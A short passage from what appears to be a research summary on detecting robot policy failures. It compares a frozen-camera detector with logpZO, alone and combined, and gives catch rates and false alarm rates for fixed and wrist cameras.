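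Adding a second detector helps most where the first is weak. With the fixed camera, Huang and colleagues' detector and logpZO each caught just under half of the failures. Counting an alarm from either one caught 64%, with no false alarms in 80 successes. With the wrist camera, their detector already caught 96% of failures. Adding logpZO increased this to only 97%, and increased the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 3.8%. They suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple fault such as a frozen camera.
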